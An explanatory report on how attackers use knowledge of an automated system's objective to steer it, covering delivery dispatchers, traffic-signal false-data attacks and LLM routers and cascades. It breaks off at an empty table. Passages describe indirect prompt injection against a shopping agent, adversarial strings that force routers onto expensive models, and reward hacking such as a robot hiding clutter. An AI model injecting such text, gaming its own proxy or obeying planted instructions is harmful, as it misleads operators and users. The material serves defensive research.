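# How attackers use knowledge of an automated system's objectives to steer it

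## What an automated system optimises, and what steering it means

Steering an automated system means getting it to take an action that an outsider chose, by shaping its inputs, payoffs, training data or workload. The system keeps working as designed, and nobody breaks into it or changes its code. The problem arises because programs now accept bids, set prices, rank web pages and approve payments, and each works to raise or lower a quantity its owner cares about, often money spent or time taken. Someone who knows that quantity can better guess how the program will respond to things they control.

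A delivery company, for example, might use a program as its dispatcher. When a job comes in, carriers send offers through a web form, and after five minutes the program gives the job to the carrier with the lowest price.

### Objective, proxy, constraint and decision rule

A system's *objective* is the quantity it was built or trained to maximise or minimise. The dispatcher's objective is the price on the offer, which it minimises. The company cares about the total cost of the delivery, including waiting fees, damaged goods and refunds for late parcels. No one knows that total when the offers arrive, so the dispatcher uses the price as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants. Suppose one carrier bids 100 and charges no extras, while another bids 80 and adds a waiting fee of 60 on half its jobs. The dispatcher always picks the second carrier, even though it costs the company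 110 on average.

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, formalise the gap between proxy and goal. Let G(s) be how good a situation s really is for the decision maker, and M(s) the score it can measure. The decision maker cannot act on G, so it sets a threshold c and allows only situations where M(s) is at least c. (For the dispatcher, M is the negative of the price.) If M equals G plus random noise, a very high score usually reflects both a good situation and lucky noise, so the top-scoring situation is predictably worse than its score, even when no one is trying to cheat. Among fifty offers, for example, the cheapest is more likely than most to come from a carrier that left something out.

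A *constraint* is a condition that an action must meet whatever its score. The dispatcher might consider only insured carriers based within ten kilometres of the pick-up. Constraints protect the operator, but an attacker can also exploit them. If only one carrier meets the distance limit for a village, it can charge almost any price there, because the program will accept the cheapest offer that meets the constraints.

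A system's *decision rule*, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, determines what it does in response to what it observes. Two systems can share an objective and have different decision rules. A second dispatcher, also built to keep prices low, might accept the first offer under 90. On many jobs it would choose the same carrier as the first dispatcher. But a carrier that immediately bids 89 would win the job at the second company even if a bid of 70 came later, while at the first company it would lose to that later bid. Knowing that both companies want low prices would not tell the carrier how to bid at each one.

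The difference is harder to see when a program learns its rule from data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The paper shows, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics, that such models could behave very differently in use. Two dispatchers trained on last year's jobs might save the same amount on those jobs and still react in opposite ways to a bid of 1, which was not in their training data.

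### Language models and AI agents

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. An *AI agent*, as *Sapien* (2026) defines it, pairs such a model with tools, which are functions that fetch information, such as reading an email, or change something outside the program, such as making a bank transfer. A control program gives the model the task and a record of the steps so far. The model names the next tool to use, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task complete. Users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that agents pursue their goals with much less human oversight or help.

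An agent doing the dispatcher's work might be told to book a reliable carrier for every job and keep costs down, and be allowed to answer carriers' emails. The objective is now a phrase, with no written decision rule. How much extra the agent will pay for reliability depends on the model, the wording and what else it has read. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that attackers can exploit this need for interpretation, because a goal in plain words is not a complete specification.

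### Cost and throughput as objectives

Operators tend to judge a system like the dispatcher by money per case and by *throughput*, the number of cases the system handles per unit of time. Both are easy to measure, and both improve when someone removes a safeguard.

Suppose a clerk who costs 30 an hour phones each winning carrier to confirm the terms. Each call takes three minutes, so it adds 1.50 to the cost of the job. If the calls prevent a loss of 200 on one job in a hundred, they save an average of 2.00 per job and are worth making. But if the company's measure of cost includes the price and the clerk's wages but not later losses, dropping the calls registers as a saving of 1.50 per job. The company is actually 0.50 worse off per job, assuming carriers behave as before. Once carriers learn that nobody phones, bad jobs may rise from one in a hundred to five in a hundred.

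High throughput also adds pressure to cut human checks. If the program awards 600 jobs an hour, checking all of them takes 30 clerks, so a single clerk can check only one job in thirty. Spare capacity gets cut for similar reasons. A standby van that costs 150 a day and sits idle most days counts as pure waste under an objective that has no term for failure. Without the van, a carrier that withdraws an hour before pick-up and then offers to return at double the price is in a much stronger bargaining position.

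That arithmetic describes an imaginary firm, and there is little evidence on how often real operators make these cuts. Dykstra gives the fullest account of how speed weakens review, but supports it with argument and worked examples rather than measurement. Meetings, sign-offs and audits developed around the pace of human work, and AI agents can produce more output than these checks can handle. Attackers can then time their actions for a flood of alerts, or rely on the fatigue of a reviewer who has approved a long run of small changes. In one of Dykstra's examples, cost-cutting is built into the objective. A security agent told to reduce the volume of alerts may suppress noisy signals that matter. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, expects constant pressure to put performance ahead of safety, since safe systems are unlikely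 to run as fast as unsafe ones.

### Steering and the attack surface

A carrier could steer the dispatcher by any of the four routes in the definition. It can change the information the program receives by moving part of the price into a fuel surcharge that the form has no field for. If the program counts rebates as savings, the carrier can change what the program earns by promising a rebate after every tenth job. If the program forecasts lateness from past deliveries, the carrier can run short, easy trips on time for a month and then bid for the valuable loads. And if the program skips its insurance check when the queue grows too long, the carrier can lengthen the queue by submitting hundreds of offers just before the deadline.

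"Attacker" here means any outsider who wants a result that the operator would not have chosen. An attacker's methods may be lawful, as a surcharge in the small print may be. The definition of steering also covers an honest carrier that finds a shorter route, cuts its price and wins the job. That does not harm the company, because the true cost fell along with the price. Harm comes from actions that change the proxy but leave progress towards the goal unchanged or worse.

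Manheim and Garrabrant describe this with a small model. The decision maker's score is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is anything that raises the score without serving the goal. For the dispatcher, X is how far a carrier's later charges exceed the usual amount. An attacker who knows the score picks situations by the product of its private gain and X. If X averages zero, that product has no correlation with the attacker's gain across all possible situations. But the decision maker then keeps only the high-scoring situations, where X tends to be large, and among those a high product is associated with a high gain. The attacker's choice therefore benefits the attacker only because of the selection that follows it. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), the research institute's notice of the work, states more plainly that optimising for a proxy gives adversaries a reason to tie their own goal to it.

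Manheim's later paper applies the idea to systems that interact, and cites electricity markets, where a plant owner can plan around a pricing program whose criteria are known. It uses "accidental steering" for cases where several parties push a system to an outcome that at least one of them did not foresee. In this report, steering means that someone moves a system toward an outcome they chose.

The *attack surface* of a system is all the points at which an outsider can influence it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary formally defines it as the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, "cause an effect on" it, or extract data from it. To steer a system, an attacker only needs to cause an effect on it, so the dispatcher's attack surface includes the offer form, the delivery reports and the customer reviews as well as the server and its passwords.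 Dykstra would add the clerk, since an attacker can influence what a reviewer sees and how long the reviewer has to look at it.

### How steering differs from other attacks

An intruder who steals a password and awards itself the job has taken over the dispatcher. Manheim calls this goal co-option, a term that also covers rewriting a system's reward or altering its output in transit. NIST's (2025) classification of attacks on machine learning leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to the older field of cybersecurity. Steering needs a different remedy, because better passwords keep out an intruder but don't stop a carrier with a valid account from submitting a misleading price.

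Much of the research on attacking AI concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that differ slightly from normal ones and make a classifier give the wrong label. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make a program misread road signs a person would still recognise. The dispatcher, by contrast, correctly reads the 80 entered on the form. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, observe that researchers commonly define robustness by small changes to the inputs of a fixed model, and they argue for widening the term to cover decisions that unfold over time through feedback.

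Some attacks steer a system without relying much on knowledge of its objective. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) set simulated robots against each other in contests where an attacker could move its own body but could not edit what its victim saw. It found attackers that won without becoming strong players. Their movements produced observations that disrupted the victim's decision rule, and the attack failed when the researchers hid the attacker's position from the victim. This counts as steering because the attacker shaped what the victim saw through ordinary moves. But knowing the victim's objective would have helped the attacker very little, since every contestant's objective was to win and the weakness lay in how this victim responded to what it saw.

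Hidden instructions are a problem mainly for language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places a command in a web page, email or document that the model will read. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) compares this with an attack much closer to steering. A user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles has 3.9, but the owner of Attacker Noodles controls the descriptive tags on its own listing. If the owner uses a tag to tell the agent to ignore other restaurants, a safety check detects the attempt to take control and blocks the purchase. If the owner instead writes that the platform rating is 4.9, the agent picks Attacker Noodles because it appears to be the highest-rated, and the check allows the purchase.

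Across six sets of test tasks, attackers who could rewrite one such piece of data succeeded an average of 84.7% of the time against an undefended agent, and 2.3% with the researchers' screening in place. The 84.7% figure is for a very well-placed attacker, which could read the agent's reasoning and revise its text after each failure. The restaurant's rating was also false, whereas a carrier with a surcharge may not have to state anything untrue.

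*Reward hacking* needs no outsider, because the system itself finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could hide things in the wrong cupboards. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that this requires no deception by the system, only an omission in what the evaluator measures. A dispatcher that learned to lower its average price by cancelling expensive jobs would be doing the same. Reward hacking and steering can exploit the same omission, so a company that has seen its dispatcher cancel jobs has learned something about what a carrier might try.

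### What an attacker may know

"Knowing how the system works" can mean several things, and they are worth different amounts to a carrier.

| What the carrier knows | How it might know | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | The company advertises that it always takes the cheapest offer | It knows to lower the visible price, but not when bidding closes or which charges count |
| The decision rule | A former employee describes the code: lowest price after five minutes, surcharges ignored, ties to the earliest offer | It can work out the result of any offer, if it can also guess the rival bids |
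| Answers to queries | It can submit offers and see which ones win | It can search for the price at which the answer changes |
| Public behaviour | It sees whose vans arrive at the warehouse | It can infer a pattern slowly, without seeing the losing offers |

Security researchers use a different scale. In NIST's terms, an attacker with *white-box* access knows everything about a machine-learning system, including its training data and architecture. An attacker with *black-box* access knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not the numerical parameters it learned. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they use the same interface as ordinary customers, and reports that recent methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than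 1,000 queries.

This scale measures knowledge of how the system works, which is separate from knowledge of its objective. A carrier that has read the company's advertisement knows the objective but may have only black-box access to the rest of the system. Someone with a complete copy of an AI agent's model has white-box access to it but may not know what instruction the company gave it that morning. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) warns that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, which would be true even if every other detail stayed secret. Knowledge is also separate from influence, since a carrier with the full source code but no account on the offer form cannot affect how any job is assigned.

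Real attackers do not always use the best methods available to them. In a study described by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred an image, which did not require a copy of the model.

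## Why a known objective can let an attacker choose the outcome

A carrier that knows the dispatcher picks the lowest price can work backwards from the result it wants. It identifies which inputs would lead the program to that result, then looks for the easiest way to produce them. Writing this as a small optimisation problem shows how much the carrier needs besides knowledge of the objective.

### The steering problem

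Let x stand for everything the system takes into account when it decides, such as offers, sensor readings and past results. Let U(a, x) be the value of its objective if it takes action a when the input is x. The system picks the action with the highest value:

a*(x) = the action a that maximises U(a, x)

Game theorists call a*(x) the system's *best response* to x, meaning the action that serves its objective best given what the other player has done. The attacker wants a particular action t, and pays a cost c(x) to bring about the input x. The attacker's problem is therefore to

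minimise c(x), subject to U(t, x) > U(a, x) for every other action a

If the attacker values outcome t at v, the attack is worthwhile when the lowest cost of getting the system to choose t is below v. The attacker must overcome the *margin*, the amount by which the system's choice without interference beats t on its objective. The attacker can close this margin by raising t's value under that objective or by lowering the value of everything else.

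Suppose the dispatcher has two offers for a job. A rival carrier bids 100 with no extras. The attacking carrier wants 110 for the job, which costs it 90 to do. U is the negative of the price on the form, so it equals −100 for the rival and −110 for the attacker, and the margin is 10. If the attacker bids 99, the program picks that bid and the attacker earns 9. If the attacker also adds a waiting fee of 11, which the form has no field for, the program receives the same input and makes the same choice, but the attacker earns 20 and the company pays 10 more than the rival would have charged.

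### Four premises, and where each one fails

This depends on four conditions, any of which can fail: the attacker can affect x, the system maximises its objective reliably, the attacker can predict its response, and the attacker's gain outweighs the effort and resources needed to influence x.

A traffic light on a fixed timer ignores the traffic, so nobody can steer it by misreporting how many cars are waiting. False reports can influence lights that respond to traffic, but only within limits. *Automated Road Traffic Congestion Detection and Alarm Systems* (Ta, 2016) describes a circuit board in the roadside cabinet that stores the safe combinations of lights and blocks all others. Someone who knows exactly what the controller optimises still cannot turn two conflicting lights green by inventing cars. That would take a different kind of attack, such as exploiting software flaws, which can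 work whatever the controller optimises. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 such flaws in three controllers, some of which produced conflicting greens in tests that left out the protective hardware.

Suppose the dispatcher picks at random from the three cheapest offers instead of always taking the cheapest. A carrier that bids 99 then wins a third of the time, and earns 3 on average instead of 9. Manheim discusses a similar method, which chooses at random among the top-rated options, and doubts that it protects a system from exploitation. In this example, a carrier could get around it by submitting three cheap offers under different names.

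A system's response depends on its objective, its beliefs and the actions its constraints allow, so knowing the objective alone may not be enough to predict it. In the example, suppose the rival's price is equally likely to be any whole number from 91 to 110. An attacker that knows the objective but not the rival's price does best by bidding 100, which wins half the time and earns 5 on average. If it can see the rival's price, it bids 1 less each time and earns 9.5 on average.

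A simulation of two cars shows the same thing. *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) defines an interaction attack as one that exploits a car's normal reactions to other vehicles without altering its software or sensors. In the simulation, an automated car pulls into the oncoming lane to overtake a slower car, which the attacker controls. The automated car accelerates hard for 4 seconds and, if it has not got past, brakes hard for 4 seconds to drop back, then tries again. The attacker wants to keep it alongside for 20 seconds, until a third vehicle is due from the opposite direction.

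The attacker's car sets its acceleration from an estimate of the victim's acceleration, with corrections for the gap and the difference in speed. If the estimate repeats the last observed value, the attacker reacts late and the victim, which can change its acceleration faster, escapes. If the attacker knows about the 4-second switch and prepares for it one second early, the victim stays trapped. The attacker knew the victim's objective both times, so the different outcome came from knowing the decision rule. This was a single scenario with an unusually regular victim.

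A hidden fee that earns the carrier 20 can still lose it money, because the company may notice. If there is a 10% chance of losing future work worth 300, the expected loss is 30, which is more than the fee earns. An honest price cut can also lose money, as when the carrier wins a job at 99 that costs it 105 to do.

### Four levers

An attacker can pull four levers on a decision, and each acts on a different part of the problem.

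*False reports* change the information a system receives without changing the situation they describe. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulated a line of automated cars in which each adjusts its speed to the cars ahead. The attacker told the fifth car that the three cars it was following were 80 metres farther ahead than they were. The fifth car sped up to close the imaginary gap and hit the fourth car 63 seconds into the simulation. A false report can also lead to accurate messages that spread its effects. In another simulation, reported in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), one vehicle reacted to a falsified message and then influenced a second vehicle by sending an accurate message about its own new movement. A filter that checked only for false messages would not have blocked the accurate one.

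*Real changes to payoffs* alter what the system actually gains or loses. A bribe raises the value of the target action and has to exceed the margin. A threat lowers the value of the alternatives. Suppose the attacking carrier still bids 110, but threatens to withdraw from another job next week unless it gets this one. Withdrawal would cost the company 30. If the dispatcher counts next week's costs and puts the chance of withdrawal at q, the value of choosing the rival falls from −100 to −100 − 30q. The threat works if q is above one third. It has no effect on a dispatcher that scores each job separately, so a carrier that knows the objective can tell which threats are worth making. A successful threat can also cost the attacker less than a successful bribe, because the attacker never has to carry it out.

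Cautious vehicles may be open to threats of this kind. Fossa and colleagues summarise an analysis by Adam Millard-Ball, who treats crossing the street as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually hold back because a driver might be distracted, drunk or aggressive. If getting across first is worth 1 to a pedestrian and being hit is worth −1,000, stepping out makes sense only when the chance that the car fails to stop is below about one in a thousand. A car that reliably puts safety first meets that condition, and pedestrians who know this can take the right of way whenever they like. The passengers cannot insist on going first, because the car gives way by itself. This argument is based on incentives, with no measurements of how people behave around such cars. Its pedestrians also want only to cross, whereas an interaction attack would endanger the car's occupants.

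*Feedback* changes how the system will value actions in future, and *workload* affects how thoroughly it searches for the best action now.

### Goodhart's law and Manheim's classes of failure

Steering is cheap when the proxy contains something an attacker can change at little cost. Manheim lists four ways in which Goodhart's law can take hold even with a single optimiser:

- The proxy contains noise, so the highest scores are partly luck.
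- The model leaves out a factor that hardly matters at ordinary values but dominates at extreme ones. A slightly low price may mean an efficient carrier, while a very low one may mean a carrier about to go bankrupt.
- The relationship changes past some threshold. Carriers might cut prices harmlessly for years, until they can no longer afford to maintain their vans.
- The proxy and the goal are correlated, but the proxy does not cause the goal. If punctual carriers tend to have new vans, a dispatcher might start to favour new vans. Late carriers could then lease them and still arrive late.

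With several parties involved, one of them can bring about these failures on purpose. Manheim sorts the results into five classes.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several parties push a system to a result that at least one of them did not foresee | Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars |
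| Coordination failure | Parties with compatible goals get in each other's way | Researchers spend so much effort competing for grants that they have less left for research |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent seeks out cases that the victim's model handles badly | Traders make real trades that lure others into buying or selling, then profit from the price change |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | A business posts false reviews, or discourages unhappy customers from writing any |
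| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the machine or data that the victim relies on | An intruder swaps the labels in stored training data |

Adversarial optimisation depends most on knowing what the victim measures. In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim wants a high true value but sees only a score, which is noisier in some cases than in others. The opponent can see how noisy each case is and selects the noisiest. Suppose an opponent submits 20 options that are each truly worth 50, with noise that has a standard deviation of 20. The best-scoring one will score about 87 on average, so a sound option worth 60, with almost no noise, would usually lose to it. The opponent can do this without falsifying any score, as long as it knows that the victim picks the highest one and makes no allowance for noise.

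Input spoofing needs less knowledge. For example, a restaurant owner can guess that good reviews help without knowing how a site ranks its listings. Goal co-option may need none, and Manheim points out that attacking an insecure computer may take much less effort than fooling the program that runs on it. Manheim expects simple agents to lose to opponents with more accurate models of them. He supports this with toy models and examples, but doesn't measure how much the accuracy of an opponent's model matters.

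### False vehicle data at traffic signals

Traffic signals allow a closer test, because their objectives are public and researchers can vary what the attacker knows. SCOOT, a widely used British system, adjusts its lights to minimise stops and delay, according to Ta's review. The attacks below all took place in simulation, although some of the systems run on real roads.

I-SIG is a signal controller sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Cars with transmitters broadcast their speed and position, and I-SIG estimates when each will reach the junction and looks for the signal plan with the lowest total delay. It cut delay by 26.6% in road tests in Arizona and California. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) examined what a single car could do by broadcasting a false speed and position. Their attacker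 has valid credentials, knows the algorithm and might park at a nearby petrol station.

The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried about 1,000 false reports on each. The most damaging report for each snapshot raised total delay by 68.1% on average, which left traffic 23.4% worse off than without I-SIG. The size of the effect was surprising because a junction typically had over 100 vehicles, and one more vehicle should barely change the plan with the lowest total delay.

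I-SIG is vulnerable because its developers limited it to two planning stages, which gives each stream of traffic only one green light in the plan. It has to finish planning within the shortest green light, usually 5 to 7 seconds, and its roadside computer is too slow to look far ahead in that time. The limit seemed reasonable because two-stage planning causes just 6.5% more delay than five-stage planning in normal traffic. Within that limit, the program first looks for plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, and only then compares delays, so a false car that seems to be arriving very late can hold a light green while everyone else waits. With five stages, the program can leave the late car for another green light, and the best false reports raised delay by only 11.5%.

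Someone who knew only the official objective, the lowest total delay, would probably have missed this attack. The system would also have been harder to steer if it had reliably found the lowest delay. The attacker needs a predictable response, whether that response is correct or a mistake. Knowing about the shortcut also made the attack practical. Trying every false report took 24.5 minutes on one processor core, but four tries chosen using the shortcut did just as much damage.

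Chen and colleagues then ran hour-long attacks in a simulation of a real junction, using traffic volumes counted from video. Delay rose by 66.7% with two-stage planning and 4.8% with five-stage planning. The five-stage attack relies on predicting the traffic 5 seconds ahead, and a real car arriving in an otherwise empty lane can cancel its effect.

The worst jams came when only some cars had transmitters. I-SIG then estimates the number of cars without them by treating the farthest stopped car in a lane as the end of a queue and assuming one vehicle for every 6.56 metres. A fake report of a car stopped 260 metres back in an empty lane therefore makes I-SIG infer a queue of about 40 cars. When half the cars had transmitters, this attack raised delay by 193.3%, even with five-stage planning.

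*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who does not know the algorithm. The attacker records the public broadcasts from cars and signals and uses them to train a simple model that predicts how long each light will stay green. Of six traffic measures that signal systems commonly use, training showed that two mattered, the number of approaching vehicles and their arrival times. When the model ran the junction in place of I-SIG, delay was only 1.5% higher. Attacks planned with the model raised delay by 19% with one false car at a time, and by 23% with up to ten. The 2018 study used a different junction and simulator, so the gap between 19% and 68.1% does not measure how much knowing the algorithm helps an attacker.

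A more recent study, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026), directly compares attackers with different levels of knowledge. The researchers trained a controller by rewarding it for shortening queues and waiting times at a simulated junction in Cologne. In most of the attacks, the attacker could add up to ten false vehicles to each of two lanes on one road but could not change the data from other roads.

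| Attacker | Average wait in seconds |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 |
| Adds a random number of false vehicles | 9.8 |
| Has a copy of the controller, trained on data from one road | 15.4 |
| Has a copy of the controller, trained on data from every road | 16.7 |
| Has full access to the controller's internals | 17.0 |
| Has no model of the controller and always reports the longest queue allowed | 17.5 |
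| Has full access, and can change every reading up or down | 56.4 |

The full-access figures come from a separate set of runs, but the pattern is clear. When the attacker could only add cars on one road, detailed knowledge of the controller made almost no difference. Greater influence over the inputs more than tripled the wait. Saleh and colleagues describe the attacker that always reports the longest queue as having zero knowledge, but it relies on a guess that the controller gives more green time to longer queues. Anyone who knew the objective could make that guess. The random attacker did less damage, perhaps mainly because its false reports were smaller. When it could add up to 20 vehicles per lane, the average wait rose to 16.2 seconds.

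A driver who only wants to get through faster gains little from the attack, but it would suit someone who wanted to cause a jam. With the copy trained on one road, the average wait on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other roads it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A fixed timer, which nobody can steer with false reports, gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction. Replacing the controller with a timer would therefore have delayed drivers more than any of the attacks limited to one road.

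### False positions in a driving planner

OpenPlanner 2.5, which a self-driving shuttle programme in Europe uses, has an objective that anyone can read in its code. It generates several parallel paths and picks the one with the lowest cost C:

C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ + w₅C₅

The five costs cover straying from the central path, switching between paths, the risk of hitting something ahead, the risk of hitting something to the side, and poor visibility. The weights w set how much each one counts.

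In *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2023) attacked this calculation by giving the planner a false position for its own vehicle while it was overtaking. In a simplified simulation, they ran the manoeuvre 300 times without interference and 100 times under each of nine attacks. The planner completed 51.6% of the normal runs. A position error of 20 to 25 centimetres cut that to 24% and raised collisions from 4.6% to 23% or 24%, depending on the direction of the error. With an error of about a metre, the planner completed no runs. Delaying the position data did less harm. The planner still completed 51% of runs with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and 29% with a delay of one second.

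These effects are large, but they are little evidence of how much knowing the objective helps an attacker. The attacker already had access to the vehicle's internal network and knew the full cost function. It used its knowledge of the cost function mainly to decide which data to falsify, and almost any planner would perform worse with a wrong position. The experiments didn't include an attacker who didn't know the cost function for comparison. The attacks also made the planner fail in various ways, such as braking, colliding or getting stuck in the passing lane, but didn't steer it to an outcome chosen in advance.

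## Systems that ration effort to save money

The traffic controller I-SIG takes a shortcut by planning in two stages, and many services built on language models take shortcuts to save money. These services spend little on cases that look easy and reserve expensive processing for cases that look hard, which gives outsiders a reason to change how hard a case looks.

### Routers, cascades and confidence gates

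A *router* is a component that sends each request to a cheaper or a more capable language model. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, derive the cheapest rule that still meets a target for average quality. Let q₁ and q₂ be the predicted quality of the weak and the strong model's answers, c₁ and c₂ their prices, and V the amount that an extra unit of quality is worth to the operator. The router should choose the strong model when

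V × (q₂ − q₁) ≥ c₂ − c₁

At the paper's illustrative prices for September 2026, a typical request costs 1.5 cents on the strong model and 0.06 cents on the weak one. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the extra 1.44 cents is worth spending only when the strong model raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 14.4 percentage points. A question that the weak model gets right 95% of the time and the strong model 98% of the time should therefore go to the weak model, while one with chances of 55% and 90% should go to the strong model. Sending 5% of requests to the strong model and the rest to the weak one costs $1.32 per thousand requests, compared with $15 for sending them all to the strong model.

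Most of the routers in the experiments below use a simpler version. They give each request a single score for how much it seems to need the strong model and compare that score with a threshold. The operator sets the threshold so that a chosen share of normal traffic goes to the strong model.

A *cascade* tries the weak model first, checks its answer, and calls the strong model only if the answer fails the check. If 80% of answers pass, a thousand requests cost $0.60 for the weak model and $3 for 200 calls to the strong one, or $3.60 in total. A cascade is cheaper than calling the strong model every time as long as more than 4% of answers pass.

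A *confidence gate* rations human labour by carrying out confident decisions automatically and sending the rest to a person. Suppose a program decides 1,000 refund claims a day, its confidence threshold is 0.8, and each human review costs 1.50. If 900 decisions meet the threshold, reviews cost 150 a day instead of 1,500. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vendor's banking example in which the program approves a transfer if its confidence is above 0.9 and defers to a person if it is below 0.5.

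### Why the estimate of difficulty becomes a target

None of these systems can determine how hard a case is without doing the work they are meant to avoid. They rely on an estimate, which is a proxy in the sense used earlier, and often base it on text written by the person who sends the request. The estimate also has to be cheap, or it would use up the savings, so a small classifier often controls access to a much more capable model.

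Someone can push the estimate in either direction.

| System | Forcing costly handling | Forcing poor handling |
|---|---|---|
| Router | An easy request looks hard, so the strong model answers it | A hard or harmful request looks easy, so the weak model answers it |
| Cascade | A good answer from the weak model fails the check | A bad answer from the weak model passes the check |
| Confidence gate | A correct decision loses confidence and goes to a person | A wrong decision gains confidence and takes effect |

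Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades in both directions. Across 33 cascade configurations, the largest drop in accuracy was 84.6% and the largest rise in token cost, a measure of the text the models process, was 148.9%. These figures don't show what a typical attack does.

An operator that monitors only average quality may not notice that some requests are handled badly. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a weak model that is right on 99% of traffic, but whose errors all fall on one type of question about drug interactions. Sending everything to that model meets a target of 99% of the strong model's quality but gets every one of those questions wrong. The example has no attacker, but an attacker whose requests made up 1% of traffic would be just as hard to spot in the average.

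### Forcing the strong model

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) began this line of research with *Rerouting LLM Routers*. They set four open-source routers, which score requests in different ways, to send about half of their requests to the strong model. They then used an automatic search to find a short string of text that raised a router's score, and added the same string to every request in three test sets, which contained open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions and school maths problems.

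When the search had full knowledge of the router, the strings moved an average of 93.9% of the weak model's requests to the strong one, and none the other way. The strings were mostly gibberish, but the strong model could usually still answer the question. Accuracy on the maths problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, depending on the router.

The researchers also tried these strings on three commercial routers whose workings they could not see. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's requests to the strong model and multiplied the bill by 1.7. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings sent every request to an expensive model, which raised the cost more than eightfold, while the others had no effect. On NotDiamond, the strings moved only 15% to 21% of the weak model's requests. NotDiamond already sent 82% of normal requests to the strong model, so it had smaller savings for an attacker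 to undo.

Cascades are open to a similar attack. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied cascades that answer questions about images. Their attacker adds a patterned border to a picture, which makes the weak model less sure of its answer but leaves the picture readable for the strong model. On one set of test questions, the average probability that a weak model assigned to its own answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. The attacker needed the output probabilities of the weak model or a related one, but did not know how the cascade measured confidence or where it set the threshold. The attack also lowered two other measures of confidence, because all three depend on how strongly the weak model favours one answer.

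This attack gets the user a better answer at the expense of whoever pays for the models. Suppose an app charges half a cent per question and buys its answers at the prices above. If 5% of questions go to the strong model, the app pays an average of 0.13 cents per question and keeps 0.37 cents. If a user gets every question sent to the strong model, the app loses 1 cent each time. Shafran and colleagues call this *arbitrage*, because the user gets the strong model for less than its normal price. They also consider an attacker who only wants to run up the bill. If one request in ten carried such a string, the cost of a thousand requests would roughly double, from $1.32 to $2.69.

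A router's losses have a ceiling, because an attacker can only undo the savings. If every request went to the strong model, the operator would pay $15 per thousand, which is what it would have paid without a router. A cascade would do slightly worse, at $15.60, because it pays for the weak model as well. (Attacks that make a model do more work on a single request have no such ceiling.)

The attack can also harm other users. Suppose the operator responds to the higher bill by raising the threshold so that only 50 requests in a thousand reach the strong model. If attackers take 30 of those places, only 20 remain for everyone else, and some users with hard questions get the weak model.

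### What access to the router is worth

Shafran and colleagues also tried cruder methods, which show how much an attacker can achieve by knowing only what a router is for. The figures below are averages over the four routers and three test sets.

| What the attacker added to the request | Share of the weak model's requests that moved to the strong model |
|---|---|
| A plain statement that the request is complex | 26% |
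| Random text | 45% |
| A string built using a different router | 70.2% |
| A string built using the target router | 93.9% |

An attacker who knows that the router reserves the strong model for complex requests might claim that a request is complex. This worked less often than random text and also backfired, moving 35% of the strong model's requests to the weak one. These routers score patterns in the text, and claiming complexity does not reliably produce the patterns found in hard questions. Access to any similar router helped far more than knowing the objective, and access to the target router added another 24 percentage points.

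In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same four routers with a different pair of models, GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B. They compared white-box attackers with grey-box attackers, who could see only the score the router gave to any text, and "box-free" attackers, who were supposed to know nothing about the router. The box-free attacker asked a language model what hard or easy questions have in common, and used the answer to write its added text. The table gives success rates on the maths problems.

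| Router | Forcing the strong model, with scores | Forcing the strong model, box-free | Forcing the weak model, with scores | Forcing the weak model, box-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
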